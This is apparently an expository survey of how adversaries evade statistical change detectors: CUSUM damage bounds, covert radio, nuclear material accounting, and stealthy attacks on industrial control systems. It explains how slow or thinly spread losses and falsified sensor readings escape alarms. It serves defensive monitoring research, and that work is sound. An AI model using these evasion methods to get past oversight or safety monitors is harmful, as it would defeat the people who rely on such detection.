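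The rate of loss still falls as γ grows. With ρ = ½, damage of order √γ spread over about γ steps is of order 1/√γ per step, so a hundredfold increase in γ reduces the worst sustained rate to a tenth. Whether this is acceptable depends on how long the process runs and on whether anything besides the detector would eventually reveal the loss.

The restriction on ρ excludes some adversaries. If ρ is 1, harm per step is proportional to the evidence it leaves, which for normal scores is proportional to the square of the shift. Total damage is then about log(γD), which increases with the size of the shift, so the adversary gains nothing by making the shift smaller. An adversary who needs a tank to overflow does no harm until the level is high enough, which doesn't fit any ρ in the theorem's range.

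The bound also covers only the damage done before the first alarm. If the operator dismisses that alarm as false and resets the detector, the adversary gets another interval in which to do damage. The bound therefore limits the total damage only if the first alarm leads to discovery, so an operator who raises γ to investigate each alarm properly may lose less than one who keeps γ low and dismisses most alarms.

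### The same square root in covert radio

The idea of covertness comes from research on hidden radio transmission. A sender, Alice, wants to send a message to a receiver, Bob, without a listener, Willie, noticing that anyone is transmitting. *LPD Communication* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a square-root law established in earlier work, under which Alice can send at most on the order of √n bits both reliably and covertly over n uses of a noisy channel.

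The reason is much the same as for the damage bound. A weak signal of power p leaves evidence proportional to p² per use, so the total over n uses is proportional to np². To keep that total constant, p must shrink as 1/√n, so the total power over n uses grows only as √n.

Most earlier studies unrealistically assumed that Willie collects a batch of observations before deciding, and that Alice transmits either throughout the batch or not at all. Huang and colleagues instead let the transmission start at a time unknown to Willie, who tests for it after every observation with a Shewhart chart, a CUSUM or the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure. In their model, Alice transmits for a limited time and succeeds if the transmission probably ends before an alarm. In the later papers, by contrast, the change is permanent and covertness depends only on the average detection delay.

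Huang, Wang and Poor (2021), in *On Covert Communication Against Sequential Change-Point Detection*, introduced a criterion that the later definition closely follows. They derived upper bounds on how much Alice can send as γ grows without limit. The bounds depend on Willie's detector. Alice can send more to Bob against a Shewhart chart or a finite moving average, which use only the most recent observations, than against a CUSUM, which carries evidence forward. Carrying evidence forward therefore still helps Willie when the adversary adapts to the false-alarm limit.

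Ramtin and colleagues derive the radio result as a special case of their theorem. A transmission raises the variance of what Willie receives but does not change the mean. If the variance goes from 1 to 1 + σ², the KL divergence D is about σ⁴/4, so the added power σ² is again proportional to √D. The total power Alice can inject before detection grows as √γ. Engineers who study attacks on industrial control systems similarly use KL divergence to define stealth.

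### An adversary who does not know γ

Keeping γ secret may not protect an operator. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of Covert Adversaries*, by Ramtin, Hare and colleagues, studies an adversary who does not know γ but can vary the change over time. In its examples, which are floods of malicious network traffic, the attack either weakens over time or keeps its strength but occurs less and less often.

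The analysis is based on g(n), the average total evidence the adversary has produced after n steps. If g(n) grows faster than log n, and some further conditions hold, the detection delay is about the time at which g(n) reaches log γ. For a constant shift, g(n) is nD, which gives Lorden's rule. If g(n) is c log n for a constant c above 1, the delay is of order γ^(1/c), or √γ for c = 2. If c is 1 or less, or if g(n) grows more slowly than log n, the delay is of order γ.

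Because this condition does not involve γ, an adversary who satisfies it is covert whatever limit the operator has chosen. Keeping the limit secret still helps the operator somewhat, since the adversary has to become ever more cautious to stay covert, but it doesn't restore the logarithmic delay.

The argument is less secure than those in the later papers. It starts from a theorem about the CUSUM's optimality that requires g(n) to grow faster than log n, and this requirement fails exactly where covertness begins. To cover that case, the paper assumes that the delay changes continuously as evidence grows more slowly. It also notes that when c is below 1, a CUSUM with threshold log γ gives fewer false alarms than the operator allows, so a different detector may be better.

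### Which side the assumptions favour

The assumption that the adversary knows γ favours the adversary, though less than one might expect, given the result just described. Most of the other assumptions favour the operator, so real monitors will often do worse than the theorems suggest.

The most generous assumption is that the CUSUM is tuned to the shift the adversary has chosen. In the previous section's example, the CUSUM was tuned to a shift of 1 but the actual shift was 0.1. Increasing γ a hundredfold made both the delay and the total displacement forty times as large, while the √γ bound grows only tenfold. The adversary in that example did not even adjust to γ. An operator can rely on the damage bound only with a detector that stays sensitive to much smaller shifts as γ rises.

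Designing a detector for a range of possible shifts, rather than a single known one, is a partial answer. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn, 2009) shows that suitable ranges have a least favourable distribution, the one hardest to detect, and that a detector designed for it is optimal in the worst case. For instance, if the operator knows that the mean will rise by at least 0.1, the hardest case is a rise of exactly 0.1. A detector designed for that rise also protects against every larger one, but the covert adversary by definition uses shifts that fall below any fixed minimum as γ grows.

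The known baseline also helps the operator. The shifts that matter in the damage theorem are of order 1/√γ for normal scores, and a baseline estimated from N past scores has an error of about 1/√N. To tell such a shift from an error in the baseline, the operator needs considerably more than γ past scores, all from a period when the process was stable and no adversary was active. Few processes are that stable. An adversary who adds something to the real process has an easier task, because they mainly need to know how noisy the scores are.

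Correlation between successive scores can help either the adversary or the operator. In many real streams a high score tends to follow a high score, which makes a lasting shift harder to distinguish from a natural fluctuation. If half of each deviation carries over into the next normal score (ρ = ½), a shift of a given size provides only a third as much evidence per step as it would with independent scores, even for a detector that allows for the correlation. This multiplies the damage bound by √3, or about 1.7, but the bound still grows as √γ. Scores that tend to alternate between high and low make a shift easier to detect, which helps the operator.

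Finally, the 2025 and 2026 theorems assume that the shift stays constant once it begins, so the adversary cannot react to the scores. An adversary who could see the CUSUM's sum might do better than the theorems allow. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Non-Stationary Processes* (Hou, Oleyaeimotlagh and colleagues, 2023) gives a limited result for shifts that vary. It extends the least-favourable approach to distributions that keep changing after the change point and that the operator does not know precisely. The guarantee again requires a hardest case that the operator can specify in advance.

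### Adversaries who interfere with the evidence

In all the work above, the adversary changes the process and the detector receives unaltered observations of it. Bayraktar and Lai (2013), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, had already obtained a delay proportional to γ with a different model. Several sensors report to a control centre, which runs a CUSUM on all the reports together, and an attacker can make one sensor send anything.

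The attacker openly makes the compromised sensor report a rising signal whether or not a change has occurred, strongly enough for the combined CUSUM to climb steadily even under normal conditions. The time to a false alarm then grows only linearly with the threshold, instead of exponentially. To keep false alarms γ steps apart, the operator has to raise the threshold in proportion to γ, so even a large change goes undetected for a time proportional to γ. Bayraktar and Lai make the delay grow logarithmically with γ again by waiting for alarms from two separate sensors.

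*Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of Transient Adversarial Attacks* (2022) considers an adversary that can hide only for a while after the change because its resources for disguise are limited. The operator knows this limit and uses a Shewhart rule. The limit makes the setting more favourable to the operator than in the covert-adversary papers, which let the adversary keep the shift small indefinitely.

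*Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria*, by Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, models attack and detection as a zero-sum game. A group of players chooses actions according to a shared public signal, which an attacker can corrupt, and the players try to detect the corruption before it harms them much. The paper derives attacks with the best trade-off between impact and detectability, and shows that a generalised CUSUM is asymptotically optimal against them.

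A monitor may have reason to hide, since an adversary who doesn't know that anyone is watching has no reason to drift slowly. *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (Lo and Bloch, 2026) analyses a monitor that can learn about a change only by probing a system, while an opponent watches for signs of probing. Covert probes cannot improve the leading term of the detection delay, which depends only on prior information about when changes tend to occur. They do shorten the delay by an amount that grows as the square root of the logarithm of the inverse false-alarm probability. In this model the monitor has to probe more rarely as its false-alarm limit becomes stricter, much as the covert adversary has to make a smaller shift.

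## Calculations from nuclear material accounting

Nuclear inspectors studied slow, deliberate change about four decades before the theorems on covert adversaries appeared. They assumed an adversary who wants a fixed amount of material within a fixed time. They could not assume a known baseline, as the theorems do, because every measuring instrument at a plant has some bias. In their calculations, this bias often mattered more than the choice of test.

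### Material unaccounted for

A plant's staff measure how much nuclear material is present at the start of an accounting period and how much enters and leaves during it. The starting amount, plus what came in and minus what went out, is the book inventory, which should match the amount present at the end. The staff then measure that amount, and inspectors call any shortfall "material unaccounted for".

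With perfect measurements, the balance would equal the loss. Real measurements contain errors, so the balance is rarely zero even when nothing is missing, and the inspector has to test whether errors alone could explain the balance. Each balance therefore corresponds to a score in the running example, with a mean of zero if nothing is missing and a mean equal to the loss otherwise.

*Analysis of Decision Procedures for a Sequence of Inventory Periods* (Avenhaus, 1982) calls a loss abrupt if the whole amount disappears in one period, and protracted if it is spread over the entire time under review, such as a year. An annual balance cannot reveal either kind before the year ends. At a large plant, the errors in that balance may also be too big for the test to detect the loss reliably. According to *Test Procedures to Detect a Loss of Material* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Sellinschegg, 1985), researchers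 therefore proposed much more frequent balances, hoping to detect losses sooner and with higher probability. This became known as near-real-time accountancy.

### The best test against the least detectable spread

In 1981, Avenhaus and Jaech modelled the diversion of material over several periods as a game. The adversary divides a fixed total loss M among n periods so as to keep the probability of detection low. The inspector, who knows M but not the division, chooses a test with a fixed false-alarm probability to make detection more likely. Avenhaus and Frick (1974), in *Game Theoretical Treatment of Material Accountability Problems*, had already solved a version with a narrower set of tests.

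Suppose first that the inspector knows the division m = (m₁, …, mₙ). If the errors are normal and have covariance matrix Σ, the best test uses a weighted sum of the balances, with weights Σ⁻¹m. At a false-alarm probability of 5%, it detects the loss with probability

Φ(√(m′Σ⁻¹m) − 1.645),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. The expression under the root is twice the KL divergence between balances with and without the loss, so the adversary's best division is the one that leaves the least evidence. In that division, the loss in each period is proportional to the covariance between that period's balance and the sum of all the balances. When a plant runs steadily, this means nearly equal amounts in every period.

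Against this division, the best weights are all equal, so the test adds up the balances. Each intermediate inventory then cancels, because it ends one period and begins the next. This leaves the overall balance, which the inspector could have calculated without any intermediate inventories. The test's detection probability is Φ(M/σ − 1.645), where σ is the standard deviation of the overall balance.

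The test on the overall balance has this detection probability however M is divided, so an inspector can announce the test in advance without lowering the probability. No other test can guarantee a higher probability, because none is more likely to detect the division that is hardest to detect.

A sequential test, which can raise an alarm before the record is complete, cannot have a higher detection probability than the best single test on the complete record with the same false-alarm probability. Zerrweck (1984) argues this in *Bewertung von Test- und Schätzverfahren zur Entdeckung von Materialverlusten*, a German report on tests for detecting losses. If an alarm at any time counts as an alarm at the end, any sequential procedure becomes a single test on the complete record, with its false-alarm and detection probabilities unchanged. The same argument covers combinations of tests and any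 statistical estimate calculated from the material balances.

More frequent balances therefore cannot raise the guaranteed detection probability, though they can make detection much more likely when the loss is divided between periods in other ways. Avenhaus and colleagues give an example with two balances and a total loss of 19.9 kg. A test of the overall balance detects this loss with probability 0.95. If the inspector tests each balance separately, after removing the correlation between them, the probability is 0.88 when the loss is split evenly and 0.999 when it all occurs in the second period.

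An inspector who wants the highest guaranteed probability of detection should therefore wait until the end to test. Detecting a loss early requires testing sooner, which lowers the guaranteed probability. Avenhaus considered the problem of maximizing this probability solved, but found no comparable solution for early detection. The average detection delay is not well defined over a limited time, because the loss may never trigger an alarm. It is well defined over an unlimited time, but an authority that must regularly state whether anything is missing cannot wait for a test with no end date.

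### Six tests on a model plant

The 1985 study by Avenhaus and colleagues, at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre, measured how much the choice of test matters. It modelled a large reprocessing plant that processes 10 tonnes of plutonium a year and draws up a balance every five working days. The calculations cover 60 balances, or a year and a half of operation, during which nobody recalibrates the instruments. The operator's figures are assumed to be genuine, so the adversary can change the real process but not the reported measurements.

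The study limited the total false-alarm probability over all 60 balances to 5%. If false alarms were equally likely at every balance, they would occur on average about once every 1,170 balances, or 29 years. An alarm was meant only to start an investigation, but according to the study, no generally accepted follow-up procedure existed.

Successive balances are correlated. If the staff overestimate the inventory at the end of a period, that period's balance comes out too low and the next one too high. A biased instrument instead shifts every balance in the same direction. Three of the six tests therefore use transformed balances, each of which is the original balance minus the value predicted from earlier balances.

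The first of the six tests is the best test for a known loss pattern and shows what is possible in principle. Two tests use the balances as measured. One compares their running total with a threshold after every period, and the other is a CUSUM with a slack of zero. The remaining three use transformed balances. One compares each balance with a threshold, another is a two-sided CUSUM, and the third applies a "power-one" test, which has a slowly rising threshold, to the running total. If the errors are independent, the power-one test can run forever with a limited total false-alarm probability and still be certain to detect any constant loss eventually.

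The table gives the detection probabilities for some of the patterns.

| Loss | Best test for the pattern | Running total | CUSUM, as measured | Single balances, transformed | CUSUM, transformed | Power-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg over periods 1–40 | 0.999 | 0.117 | 0.094 | 0.390 | 0.998 | 0.792 |
| 50 kg over periods 21–60 | 0.999 | 0.060 | 0.094 | 0.311 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| 50 kg in two blocks of six periods | 0.999 | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.979 |
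| 50 kg over all 60 periods | 0.093 | 0.085 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| 500 kg over all 60 periods | 0.945 | 0.903 | 0.944 | 0.219 | 0.264 | 0.496 |

(The blocks in the third row are periods 10–15 and 35–40.)

The CUSUM on transformed balances is almost certain to detect 50 kg lost over the first 40 periods. If the same loss is spread over all 60 periods, the CUSUM detects it with probability 0.053, barely above the false-alarm probability. The best possible test detects it with a probability of only 0.093, and the loss would have to be ten times as large for that test to reach 0.945.

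Spreading the loss over 50% more periods lowers the loss per period only from 1.25 kg to 0.83 kg. In the running example with a known baseline, a change of that size would lengthen the detection delay but would not make detection almost impossible.

The last two rows also show that checking the running total after every period, instead of waiting for the overall balance, lowers the detection probability for a 500 kg loss only from 0.945 to 0.903. For an inspector worried about losses that large, the chance of an earlier alarm seems worth this small reduction.

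### Why a constant bias hides a constant loss

An instrument that always reads slightly too high or too low adds the same error to every balance, just as a constant loss adds the same amount. Zerrweck points out that the balances alone can't separate the two, however many there are. In the Karlsruhe model, the unknown bias has a standard deviation of about 2.6 kg per period, which is about three times the loss per period when a 50 kg loss is spread evenly over all 60 periods.

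The transformed balances make this worse. With enough earlier balances, the value predicted from them includes an estimate of the bias. If the loss began before the first balance, that estimate also includes the loss, so subtracting the predicted value removes both. This is the absorption by a moving baseline described earlier, except that the adversary doesn't have to shift the baseline because it has included the loss from the start.

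A loss over only 40 of the 60 periods is easy to detect because the other 20 show what the balances look like without it. When the loss occupies periods 21 to 60, the CUSUM on transformed balances raises an alarm at period 31.5 on average, about ten periods after the loss begins. When the loss occupies periods 1 to 40, the average is period 49.5, about ten periods after it ends. The detection curves for that case stay low until the loss stops, so the detection probability of 0.998 comes mostly from alarms raised after all 50 kg are gone.

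The next table shows how the errors add up over time. It uses the study's error figures to calculate the standard deviation of the overall balance, in kilograms, for different numbers of balances.

| Number of balances | No bias | New calibration every period | No recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 4.0 | 10.7 | 39 |
| 60 | 6.0 | 20.8 | 154 |
| 240 | 10.9 | 41 | 617 |

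Without bias, a loss of 50 kg over 60 periods would be more than eight standard deviations, so the overall balance would almost certainly reveal it. With a permanent bias, the same loss is a third of a standard deviation.

In the first two columns of figures, the error eventually grows as the square root of the number of balances, because independent errors partly cancel as they accumulate. The √γ limit on an adversary's damage in the previous section arises for the same reason. A permanent bias never cancels, so the error it causes grows in proportion to the number of balances, as does the loss it can hide. After 240 balances at the same rate of loss, 200 kg would be missing, but this would still be only a third of the error's standard deviation.

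Longer records therefore stop improving detection. Zerrweck calculates that the probability of detecting a constant loss of 40 kg a year from a similar model plant would never exceed about 10.5%, no matter how many years of data the inspector collected. The power-one test also fails here, because its guarantee of eventual detection depends on independent errors.

The √γ theorem holds only when the baseline is known. If the baseline contains an error that never averages out, an adversary who starts early enough can keep removing material at a constant rate with little risk that the statistical test will detect it. The maximum rate depends on the size of the error.

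### Recalibration and a period known to be clean

Recalibrating the instruments after every period would replace one permanent bias with 60 independent ones. The standard deviation of the overall balance would fall from 154 kg to 20.8 kg. The probability of detecting a 50 kg loss from that balance would rise from 9% to about 78%, a far larger gain than any change of test produced in the Karlsruhe study.

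Zerrweck doubts that recalibration can achieve this much in practice. Each calibration removes some of the error, but part of it may come from the reference standard or the measuring method and stay the same each time. The accumulated error from that part still grows in proportion to the number of balances and eventually dominates again. Taking more measurements with the same calibration helps even less, because it reduces only the random errors, which are already small in the overall balance.

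Zerrweck proposes instead using much closer physical surveillance to make sure that nothing is lost during an initial stretch of operation, the "clean calibration interval". The inspector would then know that the average balance in this interval is due to bias alone, and could subtract it from later balances. The Karlsruhe error figures suggest that after 20 clean periods, the standard deviation of the overall balance for the next 60 would be about 15 kg instead of 154 kg, and the probability of detecting a loss of 50 kg would be about 95%.

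The second row of the table of tests shows the same effect. The loss there begins in period 21, after 20 clean periods, and the CUSUM on transformed balances detects it easily. The clean periods in that example occur by chance, but a deliberate clean interval would guarantee them.

The method works only if the bias stays the same afterwards. If the instrument drifts or a repair changes its bias, the estimate becomes out of date. The estimate also has its own error, which accumulates like a small new bias, so the inspector would eventually need another clean interval. Zerrweck left open whether such close surveillance was technically feasible and whether plants would accept it.

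### Two complementary tests

The Karlsruhe paper concludes that no single test is best for every loss pattern. It recommends running two tests, one on the running total of the balances as measured and one on the transformed balances. The first covers a large loss that continues throughout the review period, and the second covers smaller losses that start or stop during it.

Earlier researchers had proposed batteries of tests, each designed for a particular pattern, but Avenhaus reports that experts rejected them because the total false-alarm probability would become uncontrollable. With only two tests it is manageable, because by Bonferroni's inequality the chance that at least one gives a false alarm is at most the sum of their separate false-alarm probabilities. An inspector who can accept 5% in total could therefore allow each test 2.5%.

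The stricter thresholds lower the detection probabilities somewhat. At 2.5%, the overall balance would detect a loss of 500 kg spread over all 60 periods with a probability of 0.90 instead of 0.945. For 50 kg, the probability would be about 0.05, and the test on transformed balances would add little. The pair therefore covers most of the losses that some tests detect and others miss, but it still can't reliably detect the 50 kg loss, which no single test could either. No third test based on the same balances could fix that, for the reason given in the argument about single and sequential tests.

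The second test also needs an accurate model of the measurement errors, because the transformation depends on their variances and correlations. The Karlsruhe paper does not examine how reliable the test is when the model is slightly wrong. Zerrweck warns that an inspector who assumes too large a bias will miss losses that the balances could have revealed, while one who assumes too small a bias will get alarms that look highly significant when nothing is missing.

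### Testing every run of balances

Argentesi, Hafer and colleagues (1982), at the Los Alamos laboratory and a European research centre at Ispra, tried to avoid choosing a loss pattern in advance. In *Loss-Pattern Identification in Near-Real-Time Accounting Systems*, they tested every run of consecutive balances. N balances contain N(N + 1)/2 such runs, or 325 for 25 balances. The generalized likelihood ratio test described earlier covers the same runs if the operator applies it after each observation.

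The Los Alamos method tests the total of each run at several significance levels and plots the results on a chart. Analysts previously interpreted such charts by eye. The new method converts the chart into numbers, gives each run a score that also counts other runs with the same start or end, and raises an alarm if the highest score exceeds a threshold. The highest-scoring run indicates when the loss occurred.

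The 325 tests are less likely to produce at least one false alarm than the same number of independent tests would be, because the results of overlapping runs are strongly correlated, like those of the overlapping tests within a CUSUM. Argentesi and colleagues used simulations to find a threshold that kept the total false-alarm probability at 5%.

They then simulated losses in a simple process with 25 balances. One was an abrupt loss in the tenth period, equal to three standard deviations of a single balance. The method detected it with a probability of about 0.53. Testing that balance alone would have raised the probability to 0.91, but only if the inspector had known which balance to test. Testing only the overall balance would have given a probability of about 0.07. Searching all the runs thus recovers much of the detection probability that the inspector gives up by not knowing when the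 loss occurred.

The method also detected more than 70% of losses spread over six periods, though it usually picked out too short a run and underestimated the loss. These results are encouraging for losses confined to part of the record, but the simulations did not include a loss spread over all 25 periods. In this process too, most of the error in the overall balance comes from a constant bias. If the loss from the six-period case were spread as thinly as possible over all 25 periods, no test could detect it with a probability above about 0.19, according to the Avenhaus–Jaech formula.

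### Later work in safeguards statistics

Later work in game theory addressed timing, which the 1981 result had left out. *Game Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1994) modelled the sequence of balances as a game between an operator and an inspector. The discussion paper *Game-Theoretical Analysis of Material Accountancy* (Zamir, 1993) separates a static version, in which the time of detection does not matter, from others with different payoffs and choices. The handbook chapter *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also covers inspectors who announce their strategy and commit to it, and operators who may falsify the data, a possibility the Karlsruhe calculations had excluded.

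Using more than one kind of measurement can also make small losses visible. *Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (Yılmaz, Hou and Hero, 2016) simulated two related quantities whose product normally stays close to one of a few values. The simulated change was hard to see in either quantity alone, but it shifted the product by more than six times the usual standard deviation. It affected only about one observation in five.

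Of four methods, only a CUSUM that modelled the two quantities jointly detected the change within a reasonable time. The others were two CUSUMs that treated the quantities separately and a window detector with a fixed reference. The joint CUSUM's advantage came from its estimate of how the quantities normally vary together, which was based on 1,000 earlier observations. As with Zerrweck's clean interval, the simulation guaranteed that those observations contained no losses. If a loss had already been under way, the joint baseline would have included it too.

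## Stealthy attacks on industrial control systems in models and test plants

The Karlsruhe calculations assumed that the plant's figures were genuine. An attacker who breaks into an industrial control system can often falsify its readings, so the attack is limited by how far the real process can move while the reported readings still look normal.

In an industrial control system, sensors measure the state of a physical process, such as the water level in a tank. A controller compares the readings with a target and sends commands to actuators, such as pumps and valves, which change the process. An attacker can falsify the readings, so that the controller corrects a problem that does not exist, or replace the commands. The Stuxnet worm, for example, sabotaged centrifuges by changing their rotation speed.

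A detector can use a model of the physical process to predict each sensor reading from earlier readings and commands. For example, when an inlet valve opens, the water level should rise at a predictable rate. The difference between the prediction and the reading, called the residual, fluctuates around zero in normal operation, like the scores in the running example. The detector either applies a stateless test to each residual or runs a stateful test, such as a CUSUM, on the residuals' sizes.

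Engineers have used residuals to find faults for more than four decades. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) point out in *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* that engineers designed these methods for equipment failures, random faults and accidents, not for attacks. An attacker, unlike a worn pump, can adjust to the alarm threshold.

### What counts as stealthy

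The simplest kind of stealthy attack never triggers an alarm. Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, call this a zero-alarm attack. They point out that an operator might notice if a detector that normally gives a false alarm in 5% of steps stopped giving any, so they also study "hidden" attacks, which trigger alarms at the normal rate.

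Both definitions depend on a particular detector and its threshold. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) defines stealth for all detectors at once. An attack is strictly stealthy if no detector can do better than a random guess. It is ε-stealthy if any detector that reliably catches it has a false-alarm probability that shrinks no faster than about e^−εn over n steps. Bai and colleagues prove that, apart from a technical condition, ε-stealthiness means an average KL divergence of at most ε per step. Their ε is therefore an upper bound on D, the evidence per step in the earlier theorems.

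They then work out how much harm an ε-stealthy attacker can do by replacing the commands to the actuators. The process is linear with normal noise, and the harm is the increase in the average squared error of the operator's predictions. With a single sensor, the largest possible increase u, as a multiple of the residual's normal variance, satisfies

u − log(1 + u) = 2ε.

| KL divergence per step (ε) | Largest increase in squared error |
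|---|---|
| 0.5 | 215% |
| 0.005 | 15% |
| 0.00005 | 1.4% |

For small ε, u is about 2√ε, so an attacker who reduces the evidence by a factor of 100 reduces the harm by only a factor of 10. This is the same square root as in covert radio, because the attack in Bai and colleagues' proof also works by raising a variance. At ε = 0 the attacker can do no harm.

That last result holds only if every change to the process eventually affects the sensors. In some processes this is not true, and an attacker can change the process through inputs that do not affect the readings. No test of the residuals can detect such an attack.

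*Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) points out that a detector may eventually catch an attack that limits the evidence per step, because the total evidence can still grow in proportion to time. The paper proposes a stricter definition of stealth that limits the total divergence over all time, and shows that attacks on the sensors of many nonlinear systems can meet it. An attacker can then falsify readings indefinitely while the total evidence stays bounded. The covert adversaries of the earlier theorems cannot do this, because a constant shift, however small, keeps adding evidence.

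*Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (2025) uses KL divergence to measure stealth but cautions that it may not be the right measure for attacks that last a limited time.

### How far an attacker can push the process

Operators need to know which conditions an undetected attacker could bring about, which control engineers call the reachable states. In a chemical reactor, a state would be a combination of temperatures and concentrations. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reviews several ways to measure security from the reachable states, such as the volume they occupy or their distance from a set of dangerous states. The reachable states are usually too hard to calculate exactly, so most studies compute a simpler region that is certain to contain them, which can overstate the danger.

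Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, used a related measure to compare a CUSUM with the chi-squared test, the most common stateless test in this field. Both detectors square the residuals, scale them by their normal variance and combine them across all sensors into one value, whose average normally equals the number of sensors. The chi-squared test compares this value with a threshold at each step, while the CUSUM accumulates it.

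Murguia and Ruths derive an upper bound on how far an attacker can drive the operator's estimate of the process away from its true state without ever triggering an alarm. They assume the attacker knows the whole system and controls every sensor. In the long run, the bound is proportional to the square root of the threshold if the detector is a chi-squared test, and to the square root of the slack if it is a CUSUM.

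The CUSUM's threshold does not appear in the long-run bound because an attacker can use up the margin it allows only once, and the effect then fades. An operator can therefore raise this threshold to reduce false alarms without increasing what a patient attacker can do in the long run, whereas raising the chi-squared test's threshold allows a larger attack at every step.

Murguia and Ruths simulated a chemical reactor with three sensors. With false alarms in 2% of steps and a CUSUM slack of 6, the bound was 1.28 times as large for the chi-squared test as for the CUSUM. Their formula also gives the ratio for other false-alarm rates and for a slack of 3.15, just above the minimum of 3 that keeps the CUSUM's sum from growing in normal operation.

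| False alarms | Ratio with a slack of 6 | Ratio with a slack of 3.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 steps | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 50 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.9 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM's advantage is small at the simulation's false-alarm rates, which are higher than most operators would tolerate, and grows as false alarms become rarer. A smaller slack helps against slow changes, as it did with ramps, but keeping the same false-alarm rate then requires a higher threshold, which allows a larger deviation for a short time at the start of an attack. At one false alarm in 50 steps, reducing the slack from 6 to 3.15 means raising the threshold from 4.1 to 12.3.

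Squaring the residuals discards their direction, so a steady push one way looks the same as noise of equal size. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) shows that as the time between readings shrinks to zero, the chi-squared test measures only how jittery the residual is, which drift does not change, while a likelihood-based test does respond to drift.

These bounds hold only if the process returns to normal by itself after a disturbance, as the simulated reactor does. A constant falsification then causes a deviation that levels off. If the process is unstable without control, an undetected attacker can make the error grow without limit under either detector. A water tank lies between these cases. Its level does not return to any particular value by itself, so small errors can accumulate.

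Hashemi and colleagues found that the two kinds of stealth also lead to very different reachable states. For zero-alarm attacks against a chi-squared test, they could enclose the reachable states of a stable process in a fairly tight region. For hidden attacks no such region exists, because the test puts no limit on the size of a reading that triggers an alarm.

In simulations by Hashemi and colleagues, the reachable region grew noticeably only when the test value in the steps that raised alarms was 10 or 100 times the threshold. An operator who checked the readings behind those alarms would be unlikely to mistake them for noise, so the harm is unlimited only if the operator just counts alarms. Hashemi and colleagues conclude that operators need combined or modified detectors to close this gap.

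### Why detection rates say little about an adaptive attacker

A popular way to evaluate a detector is by its detection rate, the share of a chosen set of attacks that it catches. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) shows why this rate can mislead, using a water-treatment plant that controls acidity by adding acid.

A stateless test and a CUSUM, each with its threshold set for a 1% false-alarm probability, both detected a falsified pH reading, but only the CUSUM detected interference with the acid pump. The CUSUM also detected several random attacks, so its detection rate was 100%.

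Those attacks were all designed without regard to the detector. Urbina and colleagues then assume an attacker who knows the process model, the test and the threshold, and who chooses a new attack whenever the operator changes the threshold. This attacker always keeps the test statistic below the threshold. The detection rate is therefore zero for every detector at every threshold, so neither it nor the usual accuracy measures, which weigh detections against false alarms, can show which detector is better.

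The detectors still differ in how much harm they allow. To stay undetected, the attacker has to keep the readings close to what the model predicts, and a stricter test or a better model leaves less room. Urbina and colleagues therefore plot the impact of undetected attacks against the mean time between false alarms. The impact is the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attacker can cause in the quantity that matters, such as the pH. A detector is better if it allows less impact for the same time between false alarms.

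They prefer the time between false alarms to a false-alarm rate because a rate means little unless the reader knows how often the detector decides. At a rate of 0.1%, for example, a detector that decides every second would give a false alarm about every 17 minutes.

In the theorems on covert adversaries, total damage was the harm per step multiplied by the detection delay. If an attacker never triggers an alarm, there is no delay to multiply by, so harm per unit of time is a natural measure. This measure suits a quantity that moves steadily towards a dangerous level, but not every kind of harm. Urbina and colleagues advise designers to substitute whatever matters in their own plant, such as the deviation at the end of the attack or the amount of spoiled product.

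They tested the metric in three settings, because no single one measures both quantities well:

- **A water-treatment testbed.** This room-sized plant purifies water in six stages. The researchers could attack it, but only within safety limits, and its false alarms may not match those of a full-sized plant.
- **Recorded traffic from a US water facility.** The network has more than 100 controllers. The recordings give the most realistic false alarms, but nobody could attack the facility itself.
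- **A simulated power grid.** The researchers could try any attack, but false alarms in a simulation are the least realistic.

According to their survey, no earlier study had used all three kinds of evidence, and the vast majority had used stateless tests.

### The tank and the acidity of the water

In the tank experiment, the attacker tried to make the tank overflow by reporting a water level below the real one. The controller closes the inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m, so the attacker needed to hide a difference of at least 0.3 m. The level follows from the inflow, the outflow and the area of the tank, so the detector's model was very accurate.

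Urbina and colleagues ran 20 undetected attacks that lasted 40 minutes on average. With the stateless test, the attacker could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were frequent. The CUSUM limited the deviation much more, and it kept the tank from overflowing at a threshold that gave a false alarm every 170 minutes.

The 170 minutes is a rough figure because the researchers measured false alarms over only eight hours of normal operation, enough time for about three at that rate. They consider this frequency tolerable. It may be for one tank, but a facility with a hundred such detectors would get a false alarm every 1.7 minutes on average.

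The defender did less well in the acidity experiment. Water with a pH below 5 damages filters, pipes and sensors. Acidity responds to the pump with a delay and in a highly nonlinear way, so it is much harder to model than a water level. Urbina and colleagues compared several models fitted to data, each combined with a CUSUM.

With a linear model, an attacker could bring the pH below 5 undetected in less than three minutes. With the most detailed nonlinear model, this took more than five minutes, but none of the models could keep the pH above 5 indefinitely. The comparison covered only detectors that raised a false alarm at least once every two minutes or so, which no operator would accept. With rarer false alarms, the attacker would presumably need less time.

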